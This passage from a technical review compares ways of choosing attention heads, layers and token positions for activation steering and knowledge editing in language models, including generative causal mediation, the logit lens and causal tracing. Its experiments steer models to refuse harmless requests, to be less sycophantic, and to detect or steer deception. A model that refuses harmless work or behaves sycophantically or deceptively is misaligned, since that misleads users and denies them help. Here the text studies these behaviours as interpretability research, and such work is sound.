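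They then ranked heads using a score that favors heads whose outputs don't depend on prompt format. The score requires no patching. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts, and measured how well high similarity coincided with the two prompts showing the same relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads by this score did not overlap with the top 20 by patching, and the two top-100 lists shared only six heads.

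To compare the two sets as sources of steering vectors, Opiełka and colleagues gave models prompts that mixed examples of a relation with examples of translation into French. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate. For "salty", it gave a probability of 49 percent to the first token of the French word and 2 percent to "sweet". The table shows the token whose probability rose most after they added an antonym vector from each set.

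| Prompts used to build the vector | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French examples | start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Across relations, the heads chosen by patching generally steered more strongly when the vector came from prompts in the same format as the test, while the other heads steered more consistently when the format changed. A causal score measures how much a head helps on the prompts used for patching, so if the vector will be used on text that looks different, those prompts should include some text like it. But this may not be enough, because Opiełka and colleagues found the same heads as before when they patched from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones.

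### Scoring heads on whole replies

Function vectors depend on a measure that works for antonyms and capitals, where the next token shows whether the model has done the task. The measure doesn't work for verse, because no single token shows whether a reply is in verse. A person or another model could judge a full reply after every patch, but a thousand heads and 50 prompts would require more than 50,000 judgments.

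*Generative Causal Mediation* (GCM), the method that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced in February 2026, avoids this by having the model generate its replies before any patching starts. In each patched run, the model then only has to assign probabilities to those replies.

1. Write contrast pairs, such as a request for prose and the same request for verse.
2. Let the model answer both prompts, always taking the most probable token, and check the replies with a judge model. The replies are about 128 tokens long.
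3. Run the prose prompt with one head's output replaced by its output on the verse prompt. Feed the model the stored verse reply and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Do the same for the stored prose reply.
4. Subtract the second total from the first, and average over all pairs to get the head's score.
5. Rank the heads, take the top k percent and steer all of them together.

For head Z and one pair of prompts, the score is

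s(Z) = log P(verse reply | prose prompt, Z patched) − log P(prose reply | prose prompt, Z patched)

GCM does not subtract the unpatched score, s₀, from each head's score. Subtracting it would not change the order of the heads, since s₀ is the same for all of them, but it would make the scores easier to interpret. Suppose s₀ is −6 and three heads have scores of −3, −6 and −7. The raw scores are all negative, but subtracting s₀ gives effects of 3, 0 and −1, which show that the first head helps, the second does nothing and the third hurts.

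Using whole replies also has a limitation, because the first few tokens may account for much of a head's score even though the sum runs over all 128. Once the model has been fed two lines of verse, it can predict a third by continuing the pattern, with or without the patched head.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried two ways to score heads that take less computation. One is attribution patching, with the gradient taken on the prose run. The first version of the paper prints the difference in activations backwards, as prose minus verse, which would rank the most helpful heads last. This is probably a misprint, because attribution patching performed as well as exact patching in the experiments. The other, which they call a knockout, is zero ablation in the prose run, so it needs no verse activations.

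### What the experiments compared

The experiments used three chat models of 10 to 14 billion parameters (SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B) and three tasks with 50 prompt pairs each. The first task was to turn prose into verse. The second was to make the model refuse harmless requests, such as writing a speech to promote peace. The third was to reduce sycophancy by making the model criticize a haiku that the user had praised.

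Besides the three GCM variants, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked heads with the probes from inference-time intervention and chose heads at random. They combined each of these five lists with three kinds of edit:

- *Difference in means* adds the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to the head's output.
- *Mean steering* replaces the head's output with its average on the prompts that have the concept.
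- *ReFT* (representation fine-tuning) learns an edit by training on prompts paired with the desired replies.

They tried every combination with 12 fractions of the heads (each whole percentage from 1 to 10, then 50 and 100) and coefficients from 1 to 10, which gave 16,200 settings and 810,000 replies. A judge model rated each reply for the concept, relevance and fluency, and a reply counted as a success only if it got full marks on all three. On samples of these ratings, the judge agreed with a human annotator 82 to 95 percent of the time.

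### Average success and what it rewards

Averaged over all settings, the success rate was 0.40 for heads chosen by either activation patching or attribution patching, 0.34 for probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for knockouts. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, can therefore replace it and save most of the computation. The low success rate of knockouts is consistent with the earlier evidence that zero ablation disturbs a model in unrelated ways and doesn't measure whether a head can introduce a concept. An earlier workshop paper, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, reported that all of its variants consistently beat probes and random heads.

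These averages are higher for methods that succeed with few heads and small coefficients, so they don't measure how well each method works at its best. A list whose top 1 percent of heads works at a coefficient of 3 will score higher than a list that needs 9 percent of heads at a coefficient of 10, even if both reach the same peak. At the 100 percent setting, all five lists contain the same heads, which pulls the averages together.

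At the best settings, using difference-in-means steering and at most 9 percent of heads, the best GCM variant reached 94 to 100 percent success in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The exception was inducing refusal in SOLAR, at 64 percent. Knockouts had the lowest average but were the best variant in two of the nine combinations, with 96 percent success in each. Most of these best results needed coefficients of 7 or more, so the edits were far larger than the difference between two ordinary prompts.

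### Where probes did better

The results for SOLAR show how much the ranking of methods can depend on the edit. Each number is an average over the fractions and coefficients.

| Task and edit | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Verse, mean steering | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
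| Less sycophancy, difference in means | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Less sycophancy, mean steering | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Inducing refusal, difference in means | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Inducing refusal, mean steering | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When the edit added a difference in means, heads chosen by probes were hardly better for verse than random ones. This is likely because the probes read each head at the end of the prompt and reply together, when the text is already verse or prose. Many heads can encode which form the text takes without having helped to produce it.

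Yet mean steering on the same list of heads produced verse more than twice as often as it did on the heads chosen by patching. Since only the edit had changed and both lists were the same as before, the best set of heads for a concept depends on how they are edited.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also counted how often localization gave a statistically significant advantage. They made 18 comparisons for each edit, across three models, three tasks and two baselines. They counted localization as better if at least one of the three GCM variants beat the baseline.

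| Edit | Better than probes | Better than random heads | Share of all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 94% |
| Mean steering | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 78% |
| ReFT | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 44% |

With either of the first two edits, causal scores always picked better heads than random selection did, but they sometimes failed to beat probes. With difference in means, this happened only when inducing refusal in OLMo. ReFT depended much less on the choice of heads, probably because its training can adapt the edit to whichever heads are used, even random ones.

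These counts somewhat favor localization, because its three variants give it three chances to win each comparison. The tests also treat the 120 settings of fraction and coefficient as separate observations, although all of them use the same 50 prompts and neighboring settings share most of their heads. A small p-value therefore means that one list beat another consistently across these settings, but it is weaker evidence about how the lists would compare on new prompts.

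### New prompts

The success rates so far were measured on the same prompts used to compute the scores and the steering vectors. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then tested their best settings on other datasets, with 300 samples for each. Depending on the model, the success rate was 40 to 80 percent for inducing refusal, 20 to 80 percent for verse, and 10 to 30 percent for reducing sycophancy.

Sycophancy had been the easiest task on the original prompts, where steering a random 3 percent of heads was enough for 100 percent success. The contrast pairs may explain the drop on the new prompts. Each pair differs in whether the user loves or hates the haiku, so the vector largely represents the user's opinion. Steering towards "hate" makes the model criticize the poem, but if it does so because the user seems to dislike the poem, it is still being sycophantic. The new prompts were about an expert's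 views on language research, where the same vector was less relevant.

The edit may also transfer badly because Sankaranarayanan and colleagues computed a separate vector for each token position in the prompt and applied it at the same position. In new prompts of different lengths, the words at those positions have different roles.

### Steering every head

On some models and tasks, choosing heads was unnecessary. Adding the difference in means to every head with a coefficient of 1 did about as well as steering the selected heads with larger coefficients, on both the original and the new prompts. This makes sense because, at a coefficient of 1, the edit moves each head roughly as much as changing "prose" to "verse" in the prompt would, so it puts the model in a state similar to the one the other instruction would produce.

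Li and colleagues had found the opposite for truthfulness, where steering every head did clearly worse than steering 48. With no matching instruction to imitate, they shifted the heads' activations along the difference between true and false answers. Shifting every head in that direction does not necessarily make a model write more truthfully.

The side effects don't clearly favor either steering every head or steering a small set. Steering every head sometimes made replies less fluent or less relevant. But at a coefficient of 1, it barely lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the small sets that steered most successfully tended to lower it the most. Part of that drop probably comes from the large coefficients that small sets need.

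Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that localization may not be necessary to control a simple two-way contrast. They expect it to matter more for harder goals, such as steering several concepts at once or making finer distinctions within one. That is plausible, because editing every head changes everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. But their experiments don't test it, since each task switches a single property on or off.

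## Choosing the layer and token position to steer

Most steering vectors are added to the residual stream, so someone who has built a vector from well-chosen heads still has to choose the layer and token positions. They can find the layer by patching, by steering at every layer and comparing the results, or by a calculation on stored activations that needs no intervention.

### Patching first: a direction for truth

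Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to find where LLaMA-2 models represent whether a statement is true. Their prompt gave two labeled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true. They patched the residual stream from the true prompt into the false one, one layer and one token position at a time, and recorded the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Patching every position at once would have produced the same score at every layer, because later layers would have received exactly what they received in the true run.

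In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of states changed the answer. The first probably represented the city, and the second was at the last word of the statement and the period after it. The third already encoded the prediction, since the unembedding turned these states into tokens such as "true" and "TRUE".

All three groups mattered, so the scores alone were not enough to choose where to steer. A vector from the first group would be about cities, and one from the third would be about the word "TRUE". The second group comes after the whole statement and before the answer, so Marks and Tegmark inferred that it represents the statement's truth. They computed the difference in means between true and false statements at the period in layer 15, the group's last layer, and added the same vector to every state in the group.

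They scored the result with a normalized indirect effect, the normalized effect used for patching with P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) as the score. An effect of 1 means adding the vector moved false statements to the average score of unsteered true ones. They also subtracted the vector from true statements and measured the movement in the opposite direction.

The vector came from statements about cities and their negations, and the test used statements about Spanish words. The vector scored 0.85 on the false statements and 0.97 on the true ones. A logistic-regression probe trained on the same city statements classified the Spanish ones about as accurately, but its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52 at the same site.

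A good score at this site doesn't prove that the vector represents truth. The difference in mean activations between ordinary texts with likely and unlikely last words scored 0.70 and 0.54, probably because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely text. Marks and Tegmark didn't steer at any other site, so their experiment shows that patching found a site that works, but not whether it is the best one.

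### Good news and bad news

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) followed the same order for emotional content in three chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. One prompt contained good news ("I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today"), another had "rejected from" in place of "accepted into", and a neutral one mentioned only an email about the program. The score was the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" minus that of words such as "sorry" and "noted".

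Patching from the good-news prompt into the neutral one had its largest effect 53 to 66 percent of the way through the layers, while for bad news the effect peaked at 14 to 27 percent. For each kind of news, Venkatesh took the median best layer over 100 prompts, computed a difference in means at the last token in that layer, and added it at the last token of 50 unrelated neutral prompts.

At a strength of 10, the good-news vector raised the score on 92 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model, and at −10 it lowered the score on 70 to 84 percent. But the bad-news vector had the reverse of the intended effect in the Llama model and a weak, flat effect in the two Qwen models.

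A mismatch of positions may explain this failure. The patching effects tended to concentrate around the phrase that gives the outcome, such as "rejected", but Venkatesh steered at the last token. In an early layer, attention may not yet have moved information about the outcome to the last token, so the difference in means there would contain little about it. A patching result applies to a layer and a position together, so the same layer may not work for steering at another position. Venkatesh also did not try other layers, so the success with good news does not show that patching is better than another way of choosing the layer.

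### Steering at every layer

The direct alternative is to add the vector at each layer in turn and keep the layer where it works best. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used method, uses this search. Its vector is a difference in means computed from pairs of multiple-choice answers, one that shows a behavior and one that doesn't.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to seven behaviors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and chose the layer in two stages. The first stage tested coefficients of −1 and +1 at every layer to find where they pushed the answers furthest apart. The second tested eight nonzero coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around that point and selected the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.

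When a single token gives the answer, the sweep takes about as much compute as patching. In a 32-layer model, testing the 64 and 72 settings in Raj's two stages on 300 questions takes 40,800 runs. Patching 32 layers at 20 positions on 50 prompt pairs takes 32,000 runs.

The sweep takes much more work with free-form replies, because the model has to write new replies at every setting and a judge has to read them. At 24 replies per setting, sweeping 32 layers and nine coefficients would require 6,912 judged replies for one concept. With patching, the model can score stored replies instead of writing new ones, as generative causal mediation does for attention heads, and gradient estimates can reduce the computation further.

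Unlike patching, the sweep tests the actual steering edit, with the vector and coefficient that the person will use. But the best-scoring layer and position have the highest of many noisy scores, so their score is partly luck and will tend to fall on new prompts.

### The best layer for detection and the best for steering

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the best layer to steer. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the best layers for detection and steering for three behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. For detection, they chose the layer where a difference-in-means probe best separated examples with and without the behavior. For steering, they added each layer's vector to transcripts without the behavior, asked the model whether the behavior was present, and measured the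 normalized indirect effect on its yes-or-no answer. They then chose the five neighboring layers with the highest total effect.

| Behavior | Best layer for detection | Layers chosen for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the behaviors, the best detection layer comes nine or ten layers after the end of the steering window. For deception, the best detection layer is layer 12, which falls within the steering window, but the probe was nearly perfect from layer 11 to layer 20, so the selection of layer 12 over the others is not very informative.

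Part of the gap may come from how Bajwa and Poesio measured the effect. They steered only the transcript and read the answer at the end of a question that followed it. An edit to the transcript can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer moves the edited information to later tokens. After attention has moved the information it needs, editing the transcript no longer changes the answer, even if a probe can still detect the behavior there. The measure therefore favors early layers, and the gap might be smaller if the edit also covered the question or the reply.

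Steering these windows also did not reliably change what the model wrote. Bajwa and Poesio had the model write replies while steering all the tokens, and a judge model rated the behavior from 1 to 10. On new conversations about high-stakes situations, a coefficient of 2 raised the yes-or-no measure by 1.34, more than the difference between the two kinds of transcript, but the judge's rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38.

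On new sycophancy prompts, steering with a coefficient of 1 lowered the yes-or-no measure to −0.92 but raised the judge's rating from about 1 to 9.42, although coherence fell to 4.17. A sweep scored by yes-or-no answers would have discarded the setting with the most sycophantic replies. Bajwa and Poesio did not use the judge's ratings to choose layers, so their results don't show which window would have been best for changing the text.

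### Predicting the layer without an intervention

The *logit lens* applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used it to predict where steering works when the right answer is a single token, based on the share of prompts on which the lens ranks that token first at a given layer. This needs one run per prompt, so it takes about one-thirtieth of the compute of a full sweep in a 32-layer model.

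Billa tested 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, in five models. Across concepts, the highest lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase that steering produced in the target token's probability. Because this correlation compares concepts, it doesn't show which layer to steer. It is also partly a floor effect, because concepts that the lens never detects hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

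Across layers within one concept, the correlations between lens accuracy and steering effects were 0.63 to 0.92. But both tend to rise with depth. After Billa controlled for depth in Gemma-2-2B, the pooled correlation was 0.51. The table shows how much steering at the layer each method selected raised the target token's probability in that model. A dash means there were too few target prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Best layer in a full sweep | Highest lens accuracy | Always the second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
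|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Opposites and word forms | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the layer with the lens worked well, but always steering at the second-to-last layer worked nearly as well on four of the five kinds of prompt. A rule excluding the last layer was also necessary, because without it the lens selected that layer for geography prompts, and steering there had almost no effect. The trained probe was over 93 percent accurate at every layer, so its accuracy was little help in choosing a layer.

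In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a selector for free replies, which may have no single right token. For each contrast pair, they subtract one activation from the other at the last token of the prompt. A layer's *alignment* is the average cosine similarity between these difference vectors. If changing from prose to verse moves the activations in much the same direction for every question, the layer has high alignment, and one vector should work for many questions.

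Robertson and colleagues use alignment to narrow the search for a layer rather than to pick a single one. An automatic optimizer tried combinations of layer and steering coefficient for 20 concepts in three models, and a judge scored the replies. Restricting the optimizer to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the number of trials needed to get within 5 percent of its best score from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best score hardly changed on average. The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case. Most of these failures occurred where alignment at the end of the prompt followed a different pattern across layers from alignment in the replies. This mismatch can be checked for before any steering, and where it occurs, they search more layers.

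*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo et al., 2026) uses nearly the opposite criterion. It rescales the activations, treats each pair's difference vector as a point, and connects all the points with the shortest possible tree of straight lines. A layer's score is the tree's total length, so layers score higher when their differences are more spread out. Moving all the points by the same vector doesn't change this length, so apart from an effect of the rescaling, the score doesn't depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector.

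The TopoSteer paper tests the method on six personality traits in five models, using yes-or-no questions. It reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator, an earlier selector based on how well a layer separates the two groups, in 10 of 15 comparisons when steering one, two or three layers at once. That count uses the better of two versions of TopoSteer in each comparison. The standard version alone won seven, lost seven and tied one.

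The average probability of the desired answer over the five models was 75.3 percent without steering. Steering only one layer raised it to 76.6 percent with a random layer, 77.7 with LayerNavigator and 78.0 with standard TopoSteer. The second version of TopoSteer, which ignores the length of the differences, reached 79.2 percent, but its lead came from one model, Qwen2.5-3B.

That second version gives high scores to layers where the differences point in many directions, the same layers that rank low on alignment. The yes-or-no format may contribute to this conflict. "Yes" shows the trait in half of the questions and "No" in the other half, so the differences vary in direction partly for a reason unrelated to the trait. Neither criterion has enough support to replace testing the steering itself.

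### Why the logit lens succeeds in one study and fails in another

Nadaf (2026) found in *Steerable but Not Decodable* that steering can work where the logit lens detects nothing. The study covers 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each steering vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. In 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, steering succeeded even though the right token was almost never in the lens's top ten at any layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88.0 percent of the time, while the right capital was in the lens's top ten at most 5.6 percent of the time.

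Someone who followed Billa's rule would have rejected this task as impossible to steer, or steered it near the last layer. The two studies disagree mainly because their vectors are meant to have different effects. Billa's vectors push towards one answer, such as "Paris", whatever the prompt. A late layer suits this because the vector can raise the logit of "Paris" almost directly, and the lens measures how closely a layer's activations match the output tokens. Nadaf's vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. No single token can represent this mapping from country to capital, so the vector must be added early enough for later layers to retrieve each capital.

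Output length can't be the whole explanation, since the answers in Nadaf's tasks are short too. But length matters for a concept like verse, where there is no correct token to look for with the lens and the vector has to influence many later word choices. In this respect, verse is more like Nadaf's tasks than Billa's. Billa suggests applying the lens at each step of a reply or to sets of related tokens, but has not tested this systematically.

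Differences in scoring may also exaggerate the conflict. Nadaf's lens test counts only the exact first token of the answer, while steering usually counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens. At the last layer, the lens output is essentially the model's own prediction, so a low score there means that the unsteered model was not about to give the answer in that form. The model may still have known the capital.

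Nadaf also reports that the layers with the strongest patching effects overlap substantially with the best layers for steering, which would support choosing by patching, but the layer numbers only partly agree. The patching effects peak at layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and 24 to 32 in its chat version, while the best layers for steering capitals average 6.5 and 5.2. The patching also compared two steered runs, one with a vector from the same prompt template and one with a vector from another, so it shows where the effects of the two vectors differ, not where an unsteered model carries the task.

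### Token positions and layers that vary by prompt

The position where a vector is computed affects what it contains. Marks and Tegmark chose the period over the last word of the statement because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by that word, so that all statements ending in "China" fell together whether or not they were true. The right position can also change with the prompt. In LLaMA-2-70B, information about the whole statement collected at the end of the sentence for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words.

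Averaging over many tokens is safer when the concept is spread through the text, but it weakens a signal concentrated in one place. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, paired replies usually differ only in the last word, and probes on the last token detected sycophancy better than probes on the average. They never steered with the last-token vectors, so it is unknown whether those vectors would also steer better.

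Defining token positions by their role, such as "the end of the user's statement", makes sense when prompts vary in length. Positions in a long reply can't be chosen in advance, so researchers usually steer every generated token.

The best layer may also vary between prompts. A method called W2S learns to predict that layer from the prompt, and W2S-Multi extends this to several layers. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, W2S-Multi raised the average probability of the desired answer to 81.3 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for standard TopoSteer. It took about twice as long because it first tries candidate layers on labeled prompts.

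### An order of steps

The following order uses inexpensive methods to shorten the search and leaves the decision to a test of steering.

1. Divide the prompts into one set for building vectors, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Keep variants of the same question together, so that the final test contains new questions.
2. Make a shortlist of layers. Use the logit lens if the goal is one known token, and alignment or patching if it is a task or a style. Check the ranking on reworded prompts, and add a few layers from outside the shortlist in case it missed a good one.
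3. Choose the positions by patching a small number of pairs. Check on prompts of another length and format that the same role still matters.
4. Compute a vector at each shortlisted layer and steer with several coefficients. Score the kind of output that matters in use, so judge whole replies if the goal is verse. Rerun the best few settings on prompts that played no part in ranking them.
5. Choose the coefficient under a limit on damage to other abilities, then measure the damage again on separate questions.
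6. Fix all the settings and run the final test once. Include a random vector of the same length at the chosen site, and the concept's own vector at a randomly chosen layer. The first control tests the direction and the second tests the choice of layer.

Raj's results show why behavior and damage need separate tests. Gains in behavior on the prompts used to choose settings closely predicted gains on new prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The limits on damage held less reliably on new questions. Raj chose coefficients expected to lower accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point on any of three benchmarks. A setting passed if it clearly improved behavior and stayed within the same limit on new questions. Only 37.5 percent passed, compared with 72.7 percent under a 3-point limit and 76.8 percent under a 5-point limit. Some settings that met the limits still damaged abilities outside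 the three benchmarks or had uneven effects on free replies.

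## Whether a causally located component is the best place to steer

Researchers often use patching and ablation experiments to make three claims about a component: that it carries the concept when the model runs normally, that editing it controls the behavior, and that editing other places would not work as well. Only the third claim is about whether the component is the best place to steer, and testing it requires comparing the component with other places.

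A component can causally carry a concept without being the best place to steer, even in a toy model with four layers and a stream of one number. Suppose the model writes in verse if the number is above 2 after the last layer. Layer 2 adds 6 if the prompt asks for verse and nothing otherwise. Layer 3 subtracts half of the number it receives, and layers 1 and 4 add nothing. A verse prompt then ends at 3 and a prose prompt at 0. The table gives the results of editing the prose run.

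| Edit to the prose run | Final number | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Prose |
| Patch in layer 2's output from the verse run | 3 | Verse |
| Patch in layer 4's output from the verse run | 0 | Prose |
| Add 3 to the stream after layer 2 | 1.5 | Prose |
| Add 3 to the stream after layer 4 | 3 | Verse |

Patching correctly identifies layer 2 as the layer that carries the request. Steering after layer 2 works, but the edit must be larger than 4 because layer 3 removes half of it. After layer 4, any edit larger than 2 is enough, although patching gives that layer a score of zero.

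Patrawala and colleagues found similar corrections between neighboring layers in real models. Real models can also favor early sites, as in Nadaf's task of naming capitals. Neither effect has to occur where the concept normally enters the residual stream.

### Rewriting facts where tracing finds them

The best-known test of this question, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), edited weights rather than activations. It used causal tracing to measure how strongly each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly depended on each part of the model. Causal tracing runs the model with noise added to the subject and restores clean activations in one part at a time. The effect at a layer was the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring five neighboring MLP blocks, at whichever token gave the largest effect.

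They then rewrote each fact at nine different layers, for example to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. The main method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had developed from their tracing results, and which changes one matrix in one MLP block. The score was

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing finds the best place to edit, a fact that depends strongly on a layer should be easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

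Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to measure how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent, the tracing effect alone 1.6 percent, and the two together 94.8 percent.

This first regression is weaker evidence than it seems because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance probably came from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five tasks, and in many combinations the choice of layer left much more of the variance unexplained.

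| Task | Editing method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Erase the true answer | Fine-tuning one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Strengthen the true answer | Fine-tuning one layer | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Force the true answer when the subject is noised | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The gain of 3.2 points in the last row was the largest of the 20 combinations. That task imitates causal tracing, using the same noised input and target answer, so tracing was most likely to help there. The result for erasing is more surprising, because removing a fact seems like it should depend on where the model stores it. Restricting the analysis to 74 facts with effects concentrated in a few layers barely changed the results.

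They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute, because all of them add to the same residual stream. In their words, "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

The regressions concern differences between individual facts, so average maps can still be useful. Causal tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the model's state there. The experiments also cover only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

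### Facts with a known location

Tracing might have located the facts incorrectly. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, avoided this problem by inserting invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights, either the model's own or a small add-on called a LoRA. A localization score then identified the right set with an accuracy measure of 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

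They next trained the model to forget 36 of these facts and compared the two places to train. Training the LoRA worked better for 35 of them, although only about half had been planted there. Training a fact where it had been planted was therefore better for just 17. As with GPT-J, some places were easier to edit than others, mostly regardless of where the fact was.

A second experiment compared ten ways of choosing a fixed number of MLP weights to train. On a score of forgetting minus damage, random weights scored higher than weights chosen by activation patching, by 0.025 with one training objective and by 0.091 with another. The reported differences are small, and Qian and colleagues treat them as descriptive, but the results show no sign that patching helped.

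### A close match in one model and a loose one in another

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested how well tracing predicts where edits work in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. They traced facts layer by layer, then edited four neighboring layers at a time and measured how often the model gave the new answer. The rank correlation between the layers' tracing and editing scores was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

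Poor localization is unlikely to explain the result for Dream. Two other methods, a gradient estimate and zero ablation, each agreed with tracing at 0.98. Editing, however, kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. When Park and Jo tested layers directly to find the best four, they chose layers 4 to 7 in both models. In Dream, then, the early layers that tracing identified were good places to edit, but many other layers were nearly as good.

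The best token position to edit can also differ from the one where tracing has its strongest effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller model, tracing had its strongest effect at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 62 percent of the time there and 91 percent at the last token. These correlations compare layers after averaging over facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so even the 0.98 correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict their result.

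### Optimized edits at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch studied this question in attention heads rather than facts. They repeated inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues had used to make models more truthful. They ranked the 1,024 heads of Alpaca-7B by probe accuracy and steered the top 16. For comparison, they steered 16 randomly chosen heads, computing the vectors in the same way and trying a range of strengths. They repeated the random draw 16 times.

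With these simple vectors, steering the probe-chosen heads worked clearly better than steering random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. But the comparison is flawed because the same activations determine both the probe's accuracy and the steering vector. A head with a poor probe is likely to get a noisy vector, so steering it may fail because of the vector rather than the head's location.

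Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They paired a truthful answer y⁺ with a false answer y⁻ to each question x, and defined the gap between them as

g(x) = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

Training then minimized the average of

[g_edited(x) − g_original(x) − 1/(2τ)]²

where τ sets how far the gap should grow. With τ = 0.1 the target is an increase of 5, which makes the truthful answer about 150 times as likely, relative to the false one, as it was before.

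The edit itself adds a vector to the stream r at each layer that contains chosen heads:

r ← r + (a·o) Σ W_h b_h, for h in the chosen set

Here o is the output of all the heads in the layer, joined into one vector, and W_h is the matrix that maps head h's output to the stream. Training sets a and the vectors b_h. The b_h serve as the steering vectors, and a·o is the coefficient, which changes with the activations at every token instead of staying fixed as in ordinary steering.

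To find out how well any edit of this kind could do, Wang and Veitch first applied it to every head. This gave a nearly perfect combination of truthful and informative answers. Optimized edits at the 16 probe-chosen heads did about as well, but optimized edits at the same random sets as before were often just as good, so the result at the probe-chosen heads isn't strong evidence that those heads control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then drew 24 single heads at random. For five of them, an optimized edit at that head alone matched editing every head, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

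Success at a site is therefore weak evidence that the concept is there. If an edit succeeds at about one in five random heads, success can raise the odds that a particular head carries the concept by a factor of five at most. Odds of about 1 in 1,000 would rise to only about 1 in 200. The factor is even smaller for sets of 16 heads, because random sets of that size often succeed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly describes steering vectors as control handles that need not correspond to any variable in the model's own computation.

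The probe-chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that those heads may matter for the model's knowledge, even if they have no special role in generating text.

### How far the result extends to steering

Wang and Veitch chose their heads by probe accuracy, and heads chosen by patching might have done better. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that heads chosen this way beat random heads when steered with difference-in-means vectors, though the advantage was smaller for trained edits. Still, edits at random heads succeeded, so even with a better way of choosing heads, a successful edit would be weak evidence that those heads carry the concept.

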